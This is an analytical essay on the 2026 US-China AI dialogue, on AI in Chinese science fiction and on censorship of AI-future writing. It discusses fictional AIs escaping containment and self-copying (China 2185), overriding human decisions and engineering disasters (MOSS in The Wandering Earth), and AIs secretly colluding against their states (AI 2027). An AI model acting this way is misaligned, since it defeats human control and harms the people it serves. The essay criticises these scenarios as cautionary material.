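Chinese and US officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they never held a second meeting, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart the talks. The Foreign Ministry had led the Chinese side in Geneva, but this time China's trade negotiator, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, leads the dialogue with Bessent. Trade officials meet often, which may help the dialogue survive. Leaving the talks to them could also make AI safety one more thing to bargain over, although the two sides reportedly didn't discuss chip restrictions when they met in New York on 20 September (Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026)).

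At that meeting Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. At their Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for these notifications. Both governments confirmed the channel and a further round of talks by the end of November, but they described much of the rest differently.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
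|---|---|---|
| Name | Both sides agreed to use "super intelligence" | An "AI dialogue"; China respects the American wording |
| Work of the dialogue | Compare ways of testing advanced models before release | Define major risks and severe loss of control; settle which incidents to report |
| Wider purpose | Manage shared risks while continuing to compete | Move toward global governance with the UN at its centre |
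| Human control, at Shenzhen | People must take part in military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |

The disagreement over the name is mostly about politeness. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. A Chinese spokesperson said only that China attached importance to the American position and respected its wording, according to Al Bayan. In Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the Commerce Ministry kept the ordinary term. In American documents, "superintelligence" may now mean any AI, so a later reader could easily mistake a routine meeting for talks about machines that surpass humans.

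The difference over what the dialogue should do matters more. On 2 October a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, citing a Chinese negotiator, listed questions for the next round, including which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control, how soon a country must report an incident, and what should happen if it doesn't (Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*). These are the right questions, because without answers it is unclear whether the United States would have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face, where Chinese developers also publish their models.

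*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent planned to exchange good practice on testing models before release and keeping human judgment in control. Neither government had committed to limiting AI capabilities. On 29 September, Trump said he didn't want to govern AI with Xi, because that would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals.

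The two accounts differ most on the Shenzhen summit of 19 November. Chinese reports say Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also reached an understanding about war. But no written statement released after the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

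Bessent first said of the agreement that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the second version, a general could order an attack and leave AI to choose every target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Rong and Hu's dilemma suggests why the details are difficult. They thought that AI would be a much weaker deterrent if it were not allowed to fire weapons, so each army has a reason to prefer the looser version or to keep its real rules secret.

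The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. An agreement on which incidents to report would be modest, but it would give both governments their first shared definition of an out-of-control AI system.

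## Machine intelligence in Chinese science fiction

Chinese science fiction has many machines that get out of control, but some do harm by following instructions. In other stories, the danger comes from copied human minds, a company's idea of efficiency, or a computer that tries to save civilisation with little regard for the people in it.

### A robot wife who obeys too well

The earliest thinking machines in Chinese science fiction are mostly helpful. *Integrating Humans with Machines* (2024) traces cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, in stories of the 1960s, including Xiao Jianheng's "A Strange Robot Dog". According to the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions*, the scholar Wu Yan told a 2020 seminar that early writers did not clearly distinguish computers, robots and AI, and tended to portray them all as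 obedient servants with something to teach.

Kunze's *Displaced Fantasy* describes how science fiction became hugely popular between about 1978 and 1983, when the government was promoting science to modernise the country. Some writers began to look more closely at how a robot might think. Wu links Xiao with algorithms, machine learning and a robot's awareness of its situation, and Wei Yahua with the question of what moral rules a robot should follow.

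Wei's two stories about a robot wife appeared in 1981 and 1982. SF Encyclopedia's *Wei Yahua* summarises the first, in which overpopulation forces most men to settle for an android wife. The narrator, a scientist, chooses a submissive "traditional Chinese model" called Lili, who follows his orders so literally that she destroys his priceless research papers. Wei presented the story as demonstrating flaws in Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that require robots to protect and obey people.

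In the sequel, the husband orders Lili to educate herself. She reads the history of feminism, decides that he is a chauvinist boor and demands a divorce. Most of the story takes place in court, where they argue about her programming. The husband is largely to blame in both stories, because he first wants a wife who does whatever he says, then tells her to learn and dislikes the result.

AI researchers would recognise both problems. Lili's destruction of the papers resembles a danger Liu, Zhang and colleagues described in 2021, in which an AI makes people smile by stimulating their faces. Her later rebellion illustrates how a system that can learn may acquire values its owner didn't choose. But Wei was writing about marriage at least as much as machines. The courtroom debate owes more to China's newly revised Marriage Law than to other science fiction. In 1982, a year before a political campaign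 ended the boom, critics singled out the stories as an attack on Chinese society.

Chinese AI researchers founded the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1981, partly to separate their field from pseudoscience and science fiction, according to Noema's *The Ancient Imagination Behind China’s AI Ambition*.

### A state inside the network

In 1989, Liu Cixin, later famous for the *Three-Body* novels, finished his first novel, *China 2185*, which has circulated only online. In the novel, a young engineer enters Mao Zedong's mausoleum at night and scans his brain, and those of five other dead people, to create working digital copies of their minds. These intelligences already have the memories and opinions of old men, so nobody has to design them or give them goals.

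The government locks the six minds in a digital prison. Tu explains in *Long Live Chairman Mao!* that citizens consider this unlawful because they regard the minds as fellow citizens. The public then votes to connect the computer to the internet, according to the *Translator's Foreword* to an English version. One of the minds escapes, copies itself millions of times and founds the Republic of Huaxia inside the network.

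AI researchers have long discussed whether people could contain a dangerous AI by cutting it off from the outside world. In Liu's novel, containment works until voters end it for a decent reason. The novel's China in 2185 is an extreme democracy whose 29-year-old president, directly elected by two billion people, has to answer citizens' calls day and night. Tu thinks Liu meant to question whether such a government could make rational decisions in an emergency.

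The republic's reactionary leaders take down advertisements showing bikinis, shut nightclubs and broadcast instructions on sexual morality. Tu reports that Hua Li reads this as a caricature of a campaign that China's elderly leaders ran in the 1980s. The revolt also brings China close to nuclear war with the Soviet Union, according to the introduction to the University of Zurich's *A translation of the prologue from „China 2185“ by Liu Cixin* (2019).

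*After 1989* (Song, 2015) recounts that the republic inside the network lasts 850 years in its own time but two hours in human time. Digital society therefore runs about 3.7 million times faster than human society, so a one-minute discussion in the president's office takes about seven years for the rebels. This is close to the intelligence explosion that later worried Chinese regulators, except that the rebels multiply and speed up without necessarily becoming wiser.

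Song and Tu summarize the story slightly differently. Song blames the revolt on the copied mind of one ordinary old man, while Tu at one point blames all five of Mao's companions and calls them party seniors. Song says the government shuts down the entire internet, and Tu says it cuts off the national power supply. These accounts of the shutdown are compatible, since cutting the power would stop the network. But a power cut would disrupt the country much more, so a government would have to be quite sure before ordering one.

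The digital Mao turns out to be innocent. In the last scene he tells the president that 永生就是永死, which both scholars translate as "immortality is mortality", though a closer translation is "living forever is being dead forever". The danger in the novel comes from human beings, but an old political quarrel becomes a threat to the state because they can now copy themselves and think at enormous speed.

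### Bricks, patients and children

In Han Song's short story "Regenerated Bricks" (2010), builders recycle rubble from the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, which contains human remains, into intelligent bricks. The bricks become a great success and help people build colonies on other planets, but the dead inside them go on whispering and weeping. According to Song, the story is about how China turns disaster into a story of national progress. The AI doesn't rebel, and people still benefit from it at the end, which is part of what makes the story uncomfortable.

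In Han's *Hospital* trilogy, published from 2016 to 2018, an AI runs a society of patients. People lose control differently here than in Liu's fiction. A machine that treats everyone as ill can provide care indefinitely, and its patients may find it hard to tell when that care became a way of governing them.

Hao Jingfang's story collection 人之彼岸 (2017), roughly "The Far Shore of the Human", brings AI into the home. In *Automated Care in a Domestic Space*, Wang (2025) places the collection's story "The Question of Love" in a Chinese tradition that began with robot wives for unmarried men. More recent examples tend to involve wealthy urban families in which the machine helps raise the children. Wang thinks the story exposes an alliance between a father's authority and a company's interests, in which the purpose of raising a child is productivity.

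A well-designed machine wouldn't solve that problem, because if parents want a productive child and the company sells them a system that produces one, the machine may satisfy all its customers and still be bad for the child. Hao has also worked on policies for children in poor areas at the China Development Research Foundation. In its "AI+" plan, the State Council expects AI to provide companionship and emotional comfort, and Hao's story is about what happens when a family accepts AI in that role.

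### Stories written as forecasts

*AI 2041* (2021) is unusual because it was written to be technically plausible. Chen Qiufan wrote ten stories set about twenty years in the future, and Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, followed each with an essay on the technology and when it might arrive. Readers can therefore check the forecasts, which is impossible with *China 2185*.

In "The Golden Elephant", an Indian family joins an insurance scheme whose AI gives advice on everyday life and adjusts the premium according to risk. When the daughter becomes friendly with a boy from a lower caste, the system tries to keep them apart. The insurer programmed it only to reduce risk, but in a society that discriminates against the boy, a relationship with him looks risky. That prediction is accurate, and the system makes the prejudice worse by acting on it. A more accurate AI wouldn't help, because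 the problem is the goal the company set.

The collection is nevertheless fairly hopeful. Blood Knife's *The Digital Age of Enlightenment*, a hostile review, compares its optimism to *Star Trek*'s and complains that the book dismisses a future AI caste system as a worst case for countries that fall behind. The review also objects that "The Job Savior" presents a universal basic income as an inevitable result of automation. This objection is reasonable because, even if a new technology creates a need for such payments, a government still has to find the money and choose to pay it.

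Chen's other fiction focuses less on timetables and gives few probabilities of disaster. Zhao's *Scientific Reflection and Soul Saving in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the collection 人生算法 ("Algorithms for Life"), argues that Chen uses AI to ask where human beings should go from here and to examine the worse side of human nature as well as the better one, rather than mainly to portray AI's prospects or its threat.

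### What MOSS wants

The best-known AI in Chinese fiction is MOSS, the computer in *The Wandering Earth* (2019) and its prequel, *The Wandering Earth 2* (2023). Frant Gwo directed both films, which are loosely based on a story by Liu and earned about $700 million and $615 million at the box office. In the first film, the Sun is about to destroy the Earth, so a world government fits the planet with giant engines and sends it towards another star. MOSS runs the space station that travels ahead of the Earth.

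When Jupiter's gravity captures the Earth, people try to escape by igniting the planet's atmosphere. MOSS decides to leave with the station, which carries human embryos and the records of civilisation. Its reasoning has three steps:

1. The chance of saving the Earth is zero.
2. The station can start civilisation again somewhere else.
3. Using the station in a rescue would therefore sacrifice the last hope for nothing.

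The case for leaving depends mostly on its first step, that a rescue has no chance of success. If that is true, MOSS should leave however much it values the people now alive. But suppose a rescue had a 1 percent chance of success and the station a 50 percent chance of restarting civilisation. If only the survival of civilisation mattered, MOSS should still leave. If saving the people now alive were worth a hundred times as much as starting again from embryos, it should stay, because a 1 percent chance of 100 is worth 1 and a 50 percent chance of 1 is worth only 0.5.

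People save the Earth, although MOSS had calculated that the chance was zero. The burning gas falls short until an astronaut, Liu Peiqiang, destroys MOSS's controls and flies the station into the flame. The calculation might have been correct if it assumed that the station would leave, because the rescue needed the station's fuel. If MOSS calculated this way, its forecast was helping to cause the disaster it predicted, and only someone who disobeyed MOSS could prove it wrong.

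MOSS also claims to have acted on the world government's orders throughout. That makes some of the officials responsible, since they had prepared a plan to abandon the Earth and given a machine the authority to start it. The film treats their decision as a failure of hope. Arguably, a government with billions of lives at stake ought to have a backup plan, though perhaps not one that takes away the fuel needed for the main plan.

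The second film makes MOSS much more sinister. It begins before the journey, when governments are choosing between moving the Earth and the Digital Life Project, which would transfer people's minds into computers. People die when supporters of digital life try to sabotage the engines. A scientist, Tu Hengyu, uploads a digital copy of his dead daughter, and then himself, into the computer that becomes MOSS.

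At the end, viewers learn that the computer caused the crises. Peliplat's *Rating C+*, a viewer's review, quotes the computer's explanation: "The best way to continue human civilization is to destroy you." The reviewer also noted that the film opens and closes with the same image, a red dot in the middle of a monitor, which puts viewers in the position of people the AI is watching.

This time a better estimate of the odds wouldn't help, because MOSS treats civilisation as separate from the people who make it up and is willing to lose them to preserve it. The Chinese ambassador in the film, Zhou Zhezhi, defines civilisation differently. In a speech, he says its first sign was a healed human thighbone, which showed that somebody had looked after an injured person. By that standard, abandoning people means giving up the civilisation MOSS is trying to preserve.

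### Is MOSS a villain?

Reviewers disagree about MOSS, the AI in the *Wandering Earth* films. *The Wandering Earth II takes audiences to a glaring dystopia*, a review in the American student newspaper The Epic, says MOSS could be called the series' main antagonist. *The Wandering Earth II* (2023), a review on the American site RogerEbert.com, likens MOSS in the first film to HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001*. But *The Ignition of Species Being*, a Marxist reading of the second film, treats MOSS as humanity's benefactor because it builds 10,000 Earth engines, which would otherwise have taken a collective human effort.

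MOSS can be read as a benefactor because people in the film cooperate so badly. Governments are divided, and terrorists attack the one project that could save everyone. If a series of disasters frightens people into working together, MOSS may have saved more lives than it took. Its line about destroying humanity could then be a threat, meant to make people prove it wrong.

That defence has a serious weakness, because any disaster that people survive could count as useful training, and if they all died, nobody would be left to point out that the training had failed. MOSS's victims also never agreed to take part. *The Ignition of Species Being* recognises a related danger, that people may turn to a supercomputer as they turn to a god, hoping that something above them will settle their disagreements.

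The films also leave it unclear whether MOSS has disobeyed anyone. It could be carrying out an instruction to preserve civilisation, in which case the people who wrote the instruction share the blame. At the 2020 seminar, before the second film came out, the writer Fei Dao compared humans to parents who choose what values to teach their AI. He cited MOSS as an example of a machine whose conclusions contradict the heroes' values. His point also fits the paper-clip machine described on *Qiushi*'s website, but MOSS is easier to argue about because its apparent goal is one that people share.

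### After the language models arrived

Fei Dao's "Storytelling Robot" has become more topical with age. *The Storytelling Robot* (Fei Dao and Ash, 2025) republishes an older fairy tale about a king who loves stories. His subjects have become too frightened to tell him any, so he orders his scientists to build a robot that can. In the tale, which LARB China Channel also published, the scientists install every known story in the robot's brain. Its first efforts are lifeless, but it improves under their supervision.

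This is surprisingly close to how companies train language models, including their use of human feedback. It also shows a limit of the method, because the robot's job is to please one powerful listener every night, which gives it every reason to learn his taste but no particular reason to learn what is true.

In Shine's *Tomorrow is today*, a science fiction author describes AI fulfilling a vision of the future sooner than expected. The author concludes that understanding human nature often matters more than technical detail, because each wave of technology leads for only a few years. The author also wants governments to help workers retrain. *AI 2041* supports the point about human nature, because the insurance company's badly chosen goal will remain interesting even after Lee's technical predictions go out of date.

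At the 2020 seminar, the novelist Baoshu thought that training machines to imitate human thinking was unlikely to produce the strong AI that people imagine, though he wouldn't rule it out. He expected strong AI to require a radically different design, with a mind much less like ours. Six years later, Zhipu and Tencent are betting that the approach he doubted will lead to systems that improve themselves. The technical route affects the story a novelist can tell, because an AI trained on human writing might inherit human faults, while the stranger machine Baoshu expected might have faults that nobody has thought to write about.

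Recent discussions of robots are mixed. *From fiction to reality* (Zhang, 2026) contrasts *Living With Robots*, whose hero is a warm, clumsy robot housemate called LW31, with Jiang Bo's *The Gate of Machines*, in which people merge with machines until the two are hard to tell apart. *Living With Robots* won China's Nebula Award in 2023, which shows that the cheerful tradition of the 1970s continues, though one prize doesn't establish that readers prefer friendly robots.

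### Does Chinese fiction fear AI less?

People often say that Chinese culture is more relaxed about AI than Western culture, and the early fiction gives this view some support. In Ye Yonglie's *Little Smarty Travels to the Future* (1978), a boy tours a city where a central system directs driverless vehicles and guides explain how everything works. *From Computable Society to Predictive Mutual Alienation*, a self-published paper, argues that such stories are less anxious than Western fiction about cybernetics because a planned economy had already made it seem legitimate to regulate society as a single system.

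The contrast between *Little Smarty* and *2001* may have little to do with national attitudes to machines, because the first is a Chinese children's book and the second is an American and British film for adults. Song points out that officials in socialist China classed science fiction as children's literature, which encouraged optimism and correct politics. The government was also promoting the genre to win support for modernisation. *The Jetsons* would be a fairer comparison, and the contrast would be much smaller.

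The claim also doesn't fit much of the later work. Song dates a darker "new wave" from 1989, when disillusionment after Tiananmen began to complicate the older optimism. He finds that prosperity in these stories tends to lead to catastrophe. *China 2185*, "Regenerated Bricks" and the *Wandering Earth* films are counterexamples to the claim, and so is Wei's first story, which appeared during the supposedly cheerful period. Shine's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future* says that *Artificial Gods*, an anthology of 14 AI stories by 12 Chinese writers, includes both destructive and innocent machines, and that the collection as a whole is about worries over a future with AI.

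The two traditions are not independent, either. Chen told the 2020 seminar that his generation began by imitating Western writers. The scholar Sanfeng said it was hard to exaggerate the influence of the British series *Black Mirror* on recent Chinese AI fiction, citing stories by Xia Jia, Baoshu, Chen and Hao. Xia Jia attributed the genre's differences to China's particular experience of becoming modern, not to any essential "Chineseness". If Chinese writers have borrowed many of their fears from abroad, counting those fears won't show which attitudes are distinctively Chinese.

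These arguments rest on works that critics chose to illustrate their points. A systematic test would take a random sample of AI stories from both countries, published in the same years and for readers of the same age. Researchers would record whether the machine harms anyone, whether it disobeys, who gets the blame and whether people regain control. They would also need to decide whether to weight every work equally or by the size of its audience. Equal weighting would count each *Wandering Earth* film the same as an obscure magazine story, while with audience weighting MOSS could outweigh everything else in the Chinese sample.

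The works discussed here suggest a narrower pattern, in which people usually share the blame with the machine. Lili's husband gives bad orders, voters free the minds in *China 2185*, and an insurance company chooses a harmful goal. This pattern isn't unique to China, since Mary Shelley also blamed Frankenstein for abandoning his creature. The safest conclusion is that Chinese fiction was more cheerful about intelligent machines when it was written mainly for children and in support of modernisation, and that fear of them has been common in it since 1989.

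### What the public can learn from MOSS, and officials can't

Fiction is good evidence that an idea is familiar. A Chinese official who warns about an AI with the wrong goal can assume that many listeners have seen a film in which such an AI causes great destruction. Feng goes further in *Beyond poetic nostalgia* and argues that Chinese science fiction helps society to interpret and judge new technologies. This is plausible, and Weng's borrowing of the "Wallfacers" is one small example. But to show that fiction changed public expectations, researchers would have to survey people's expectations before and after they saw the film, or compare viewers with similar people who didn't see it.

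Ticket sales can't replace such a survey, because people went to see *The Wandering Earth* for its stars and special effects as well as its plot, and many probably enjoyed MOSS without expecting a real one. Domino Theory's *The Robotics of Liberation and Control* reports both pride in Chinese robotics and a fear that machines in the home threaten something uniquely human, and one person can easily feel both. Hua Li, quoted in the same article, attributes the genre's recent popularity partly to government encouragement, which in 2020 included official guidelines for science fiction films.

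However, state support doesn't make the films' plots government policy. China Film Group, a state company, co-produced both *Wandering Earth* films, so a state-backed film could show an AI causing worldwide disasters, at least when the world government rather than Beijing was in charge of it. *What can a science fiction blockbuster teach us about China's worldview?* (Jenco, 2024) discusses the second film as a guide to how China sees shared global problems. The film may be a useful guide to the values filmmakers and officials like to present, such as international cooperation under wise Chinese leadership. But it provides almost no evidence of what those officials expect from AI, or whether they would give a real system the powers MOSS has in the films.

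## What censorship removes from writing about AI futures

Unlike the *Wandering Earth* films, *AI 2027* gives China's real government a leading role and portrays it unflatteringly. Chinese editors who wanted to cover the story in April 2025 had to decide how much of that portrayal to repeat.

### Nine Chinese versions of *AI 2027*

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a 2025 study, analyses nine items found by searching Chinese news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs. Most date from 4 to 7 April, the first days after the scenario came out.

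| Item | Known reach | What happened to China |
|---|---|---|
| Article on WeChat, Sina Finance and The Paper | Unknown, but the sites are large | Missing from the timeline |
| Discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site | 155,480 views | Openly debated |
| Video walkthrough on Bilibili | 105 views | Mostly kept, without protests against the Chinese government |
| Clip on Bilibili from a podcast with Kokotajlo | 844 views | Clip ends before the part on racing China |
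| Weibo post from an account linked to Peking University | Not given | One brief mention of the race |
| Liu Wei's personal blog | Not given | Kept, under the nickname 东大 ("East Big") |
| "A Science Fiction Article" on Juejin, a site for programmers | 24 views | Kept, including model theft and Taiwan |
| Post on Tencent News | One like, one comment | Rivalry missing; a joke about China "awakening" kept |
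| Post on the small site Yumiok | Not given | Missing |

Within a day of AI 2027's release, the AI news outlet 新智元 ("New Intelligence Era") had published a summary with an eight-entry timeline. The timeline skips from early 2026 to late 2026 and then to March 2027, leaving out China's nationalisation of AI research in mid-2026 and its theft of Agent-2 in February 2027. It also lists Agent-2 as "born" in March, a month after the theft. The editors dropped some harmless months too, but they are unlikely to have omitted both Chinese turning points by accident.

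The article kept the frightening parts. In the last entry, humans have only a few months left to control their future, and the article reports Kokotajlo's view that AI has a 70 percent chance of destroying humanity. It also quotes critics who found the scenario unscientific. If an editor had been worried mainly about panic, they would presumably have cut the 70 percent estimate first.

The Zhihu discussion was far franker. Many users complained that the scenario was anti-Chinese, and one asked why former OpenAI employees hated China when so many of the company's staff were Chinese immigrants. Others called it "semi-science fiction" written to influence American policy, or questioned its assumptions about chip controls and how hard it is to align AI with human goals. Some wanted Beijing to take Taiwan. Zhihu selected the thread as a trending post and locked it on 7 April. This was the busiest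 discussion in the sample and one of the most open, but defending China against a foreign story is fairly safe. A user who thought the part about Chinese spies was realistic might have been more careful about saying so.

Not every omission in the table looks political. The podcast clip contains the first four sections of a three-hour interview, in order, and nothing after them, so the uploader may have got tired of subtitling it. The researchers suspect that the uploader avoided sensitive subjects, because the sections on China and on AI with the wrong goals are missing. But a section on whether superintelligence could transform science is also missing, and that subject is unlikely to be sensitive.

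The nine items also weren't independent decisions. Several describe the 71-page scenario as 76 pages long, so their writers were probably copying from each other. Yumiok's post repeats the mistake and also leaves out China, perhaps because its author worked from a summary that already omitted it.

Nine items from a few days can't establish how Chinese media treat AGI in general. Posts that platforms had deleted would be the best evidence of censorship, but the researchers could find only what was still online. They also couldn't tell whether the timeline left out China because of a cautious writer, an editor, a company guideline or an official order.

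### Who can stop a text, and when

In China, books and films need approval before release, while web posts usually appear first and may be removed later.

Under the State Council's Regulations on the Administration of Publication (出版管理条例), only state-approved publishing houses may issue books. They may not print anything that endangers national unity, sovereignty or territorial integrity. They must also report books on major topics involving national security or social stability before publishing them. These rules are broad enough to cover a novel in which an AI overthrows the Party, even if they don't mention AI.

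The Film Industry Promotion Law, in force since 2017, requires producers to file a synopsis before shooting, or a whole script if the subject involves matters such as national security or diplomacy. Nobody may show the finished film in cinemas or put it online without a release permit. A producer can lose the entire budget if the permit is refused because of the ending, and so has a strong reason to choose a safe one at the start.

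Television has its own rules. Global Voices (2016) reports that the 2010 provisions on drama content contained eleven principles but no list of forbidden scenes, which left producers some freedom. In December 2015, two industry associations close to the Party issued a much more specific list covering violence, police investigations and departures from historical fact. The associations weren't regulators, but the broadcasting regulator's head of television told producers to follow the list. Radio Free Asia's *China To Clamp Down on Magic, Demons, 'Historical Taboos' in TV Dramas* reports that rules from 2018 also required dramas to keep to the Party line on the system of government.

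The main rules for online writing are the Cyberspace Administration's Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem (网络信息内容生态治理规定), in force since March 2020. They make platforms responsible for checking what users post. A platform can warn users, limit what they can do, suspend their updates or close their accounts. Someone who runs an independent website in China has to register it with the authorities. Liu Wei used WordPress, which is hard to run from inside China, so the researchers wondered whether he lived abroad. If he did, his frankness is weak evidence of what a mainland blogger can write.

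Academics face a check much earlier, when they apply for funding. The National Social Science Fund, whose office belongs to the Party's publicity department, issues guides to the topics it wants scholars to study. Under its application notices, experts must also appraise a project's final results before publication, and publishing without authorisation ends the grant. A scholar who wanted to write about the Party losing control of an AI could look for other funding, but would more likely choose a different topic.

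The last kind of text, the internal reports (内参) that researchers write for officials, never reaches the public. The Law on Guarding State Secrets allows the authorities to classify these reports. Since its 2024 revision, the law has also covered "work secrets", which aren't state secrets but could do some harm if they leaked. A scenario written for officials could therefore stay hidden even if it contained no state secrets.

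None of these rules shows who made a particular cut. In Index on Censorship's *China coup rumours trigger web crackdown*, the popular writer Han Han describes how his posts disappeared. Even if the propaganda department and the publishing regulator had no objection, he says, any other department could "wipe your essay away with a simple phone call". Because a phone call leaves no public record, even the writer has to guess who ordered the deletion.

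The cause of a change is clear when someone involved explains it, as Liu Cixin did in an interview about *The Three-Body Problem*. He wanted to open the novel with the violence of the Cultural Revolution. His publisher feared that the scenes would never get past the censors and moved them to a less conspicuous place later in the book, according to Ohio State University's *Ken Liu on Chinese sci-fi*. Liu Cixin reluctantly agreed, though he thought the change weakened the novel. Song notes that Mao's name also disappeared from the printed version. Without the interview, a reader comparing the versions could easily have assumed that censors ordered the scenes moved.

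### Limits on science fiction since 1983

Chinese critics attacked stories about gloomy futures before the state did. In 1981 Ye Yonglie published a story about a selfish man whose clone grows up equally selfish and murders him for money. Ye meant to criticise capitalist greed, but a reviewer in *China Youth Daily* asked what would become of humanity's bright future if science developed like this. Another critic accused the story of abandoning both Marxism and science. Zhan Ling (2014), in *1980年代前期中國科幻小說的轉型*, traces this anger to the period after the Cultural Revolution, when the leadership had staked China's modernisation on science and people treated belief in scientific progress as a test of political loyalty.

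Writers could still answer back at that stage, and twelve of them defended Ye in a joint letter. The campaign against "spiritual pollution" ended the argument in the autumn of 1983. Party leaders raised the subject at a Central Committee meeting in October, and the national association of popular science writers held two meetings that singled out science fiction. On 5 November, *People's Daily* printed a commentary saying that a very small number of science fiction stories showed bad political tendencies. By 1986, only one science fiction magazine was left in China.

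The campaign wasn't the only cause. Zheng Wenguang, a leading writer, had stopped writing after a stroke that April, and others had tired of the quarrels and moved to different genres. In December 1984 the State Council cut subsidies for many literary magazines and told them to support themselves financially. Zhan concludes that political and financial pressure together closed several publications. Someone judging only by how little was published in 1986 would probably have overestimated the effect of censorship.

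The next well-known restriction, in 2011, was about travelling into the past. Dramas in which a modern heroine wakes up in imperial China were popular on television. The broadcasting regulator complained that they distorted history and promoted 封建迷信、宿命论和轮回转世 ("feudal superstition, fatalism and reincarnation"), according to NTD, a broadcaster hostile to the Communist Party. Peking University's *Taming the time travels* (2011) quotes a blogger who predicted that China would ban dreaming next. Many reports called the regulator's complaint a ban, though the wording NTD quotes is a criticism.

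This episode is limited evidence of how censors treat stories about the future. The regulator was defending official history in the year of the Party's 90th anniversary, and a story set in 2050 doesn't rewrite that history. The critic Raymond Zhou pointed out in Backstage's *China Bans Time Travel Films and Shows* that censors left time travel alone in books and theatre, so an idea that worried them on television, with its enormous audience, could still appear in a novel.

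By 2020 the state wanted more science fiction. On 7 August that year, the China Film Administration and the China Association for Science and Technology issued ten measures to develop science fiction films, as Xinhua's *China to further promote development of sci-fi films* (2020) reported. They include tax relief, loans, special festival sections and recommendations to schoolchildren, according to Guangming Daily. Under the guideline, filmmakers should also implement Xi's political thought and "highlight Chinese values", according to RADII's *Chinese Film Authorities Put Sci-Fi at Heart of “Movie Superpower” Plan*. The film administration belongs to the Party's publicity department, so the same department helps finance the films and decides whether people may see them. Some experts told Shen (2020) that they doubted the state could produce better science fiction this way.

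Authors also have a financial reason to work in the more tightly controlled media. *《2026 中国科幻产业报告》解读* (Chen Ling and Yao Lifen, 2026) puts the Chinese science fiction industry's 2025 revenue at 126.1 billion yuan. Printed books and magazines earned 830 million of that, less than 1 percent, and most of the rest came from films, television, games, merchandise and tourism. An author who hopes for a film deal has to think about the film censors while writing the book.

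*China 2185* had none of these prospects. Liu finished it about two months before the army crushed the Tiananmen protests, according to the University of Zurich. A novel that revives Mao as a computer program would have been hard to publish at any time, and its internet uprising against the government probably made it harder to publish after June 1989. Wikipedia's *China 2185* says it was still not officially in print in 2026. But none of these accounts describes a censor rejecting the manuscript, and Liu may not have found a publisher willing to submit it. The text is still available online, as is much other unprinted science fiction, according to ChinaFile's *Healthy Words*.

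### What authors can and can't publish

The examples suggest that Chinese authors have more trouble with stories in which the Party loses power than with stories in which everyone dies.

| Subject | Text | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Party rule ends | The "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* | A Bilibili presenter skipped the protests against the government |
| Party rule rests on a crackdown that everyone has forgotten | Chan Koonchung's novel *The Fat Years* (2009) | Not published in mainland China |
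| A Chinese AI betrays the state | The secret deal between the two countries' AIs in *AI 2027* | Missing from the timeline on Sina Finance; kept on Liu Wei's blog |
| Conflict over Taiwan | *AI 2027* | Kept in the Juejin post that 24 people had seen |
| Human extinction | Kokotajlo's 70 percent estimate | Printed by Sina Finance and The Paper |
| Mass loss of work and income | Zhou Tianyong's essay | Published in September 2026 |
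| Growth through technology at a terrible human cost | Han Song's "Regenerated Bricks" | Printed by a literary magazine in 2010 |

The first four subjects are not completely forbidden. The Juejin author could mention Taiwan and stolen models, perhaps because the title labelled the piece science fiction and perhaps because hardly anyone read it. Zhihu users could discuss taking Taiwan as long as they supported it. It seems nearly impossible for a large mainland outlet to publish a realistic story in which China starts a war and loses, or in which an AI captures the Party leadership. *The Fat Years* has no rebellious AI, but its fate is a reasonable guide because it imagines the Party's near future without flattering the Party.

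Criticism is easier to publish when it is indirect. Wang Jinkang's novel *Ant Life* (2007) describes a scientist who makes a village perfectly unselfish and ends up as its dictator. One character concludes that nobody has a reliable way to produce rulers who stay kind. A state publisher in Fujian printed the novel despite its obvious parallel with Mao. Song also discusses Wang's "The Reincarnated Giant", an allegory of China's appetite for growth, which, unusually, came out under a pseudonym. The pseudonym suggests that Wang or his publisher saw some risk in criticising growth.

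A text's tone can matter to censors as much as its subject. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration began a two-month campaign against content that 恶意挑动负面情绪 ("maliciously stirs up negative emotions"). It told platforms to look for posts that spread panic and anxiety or were too pessimistic, such as claims that hard work or study is useless. A blogger who wrote that AI would make every graduate unemployable might well have qualified. Yet only a week earlier, two bodies under the same regulator had written in the national safety framework that labour was losing its value. The difference is probably who was speaking and how readers were expected to respond. The framework's readers were officials and developers who could adjust policy, whereas the blogger's readers might just give up. It is unclear whether the campaign removed any forecasts about AI.

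### Does silence about AGI mean that officials are worried?

The researchers who studied the coverage proposed using censorship as a signal. If Beijing came to see AGI as an urgent matter of national security, they expected three changes:

1. Censors would block foreign AGI forecasts more consistently, especially those about competition with China.
2. The authorities would control Chinese discussion of AI more tightly, and it would become more uniform.
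3. Official messages about China's AI abilities and ambitions would appear.

If *AI 2027* continued to circulate, that could mean AGI was not yet a priority. The idea is attractive because outsiders can monitor websites much more easily than Politburo deliberations.

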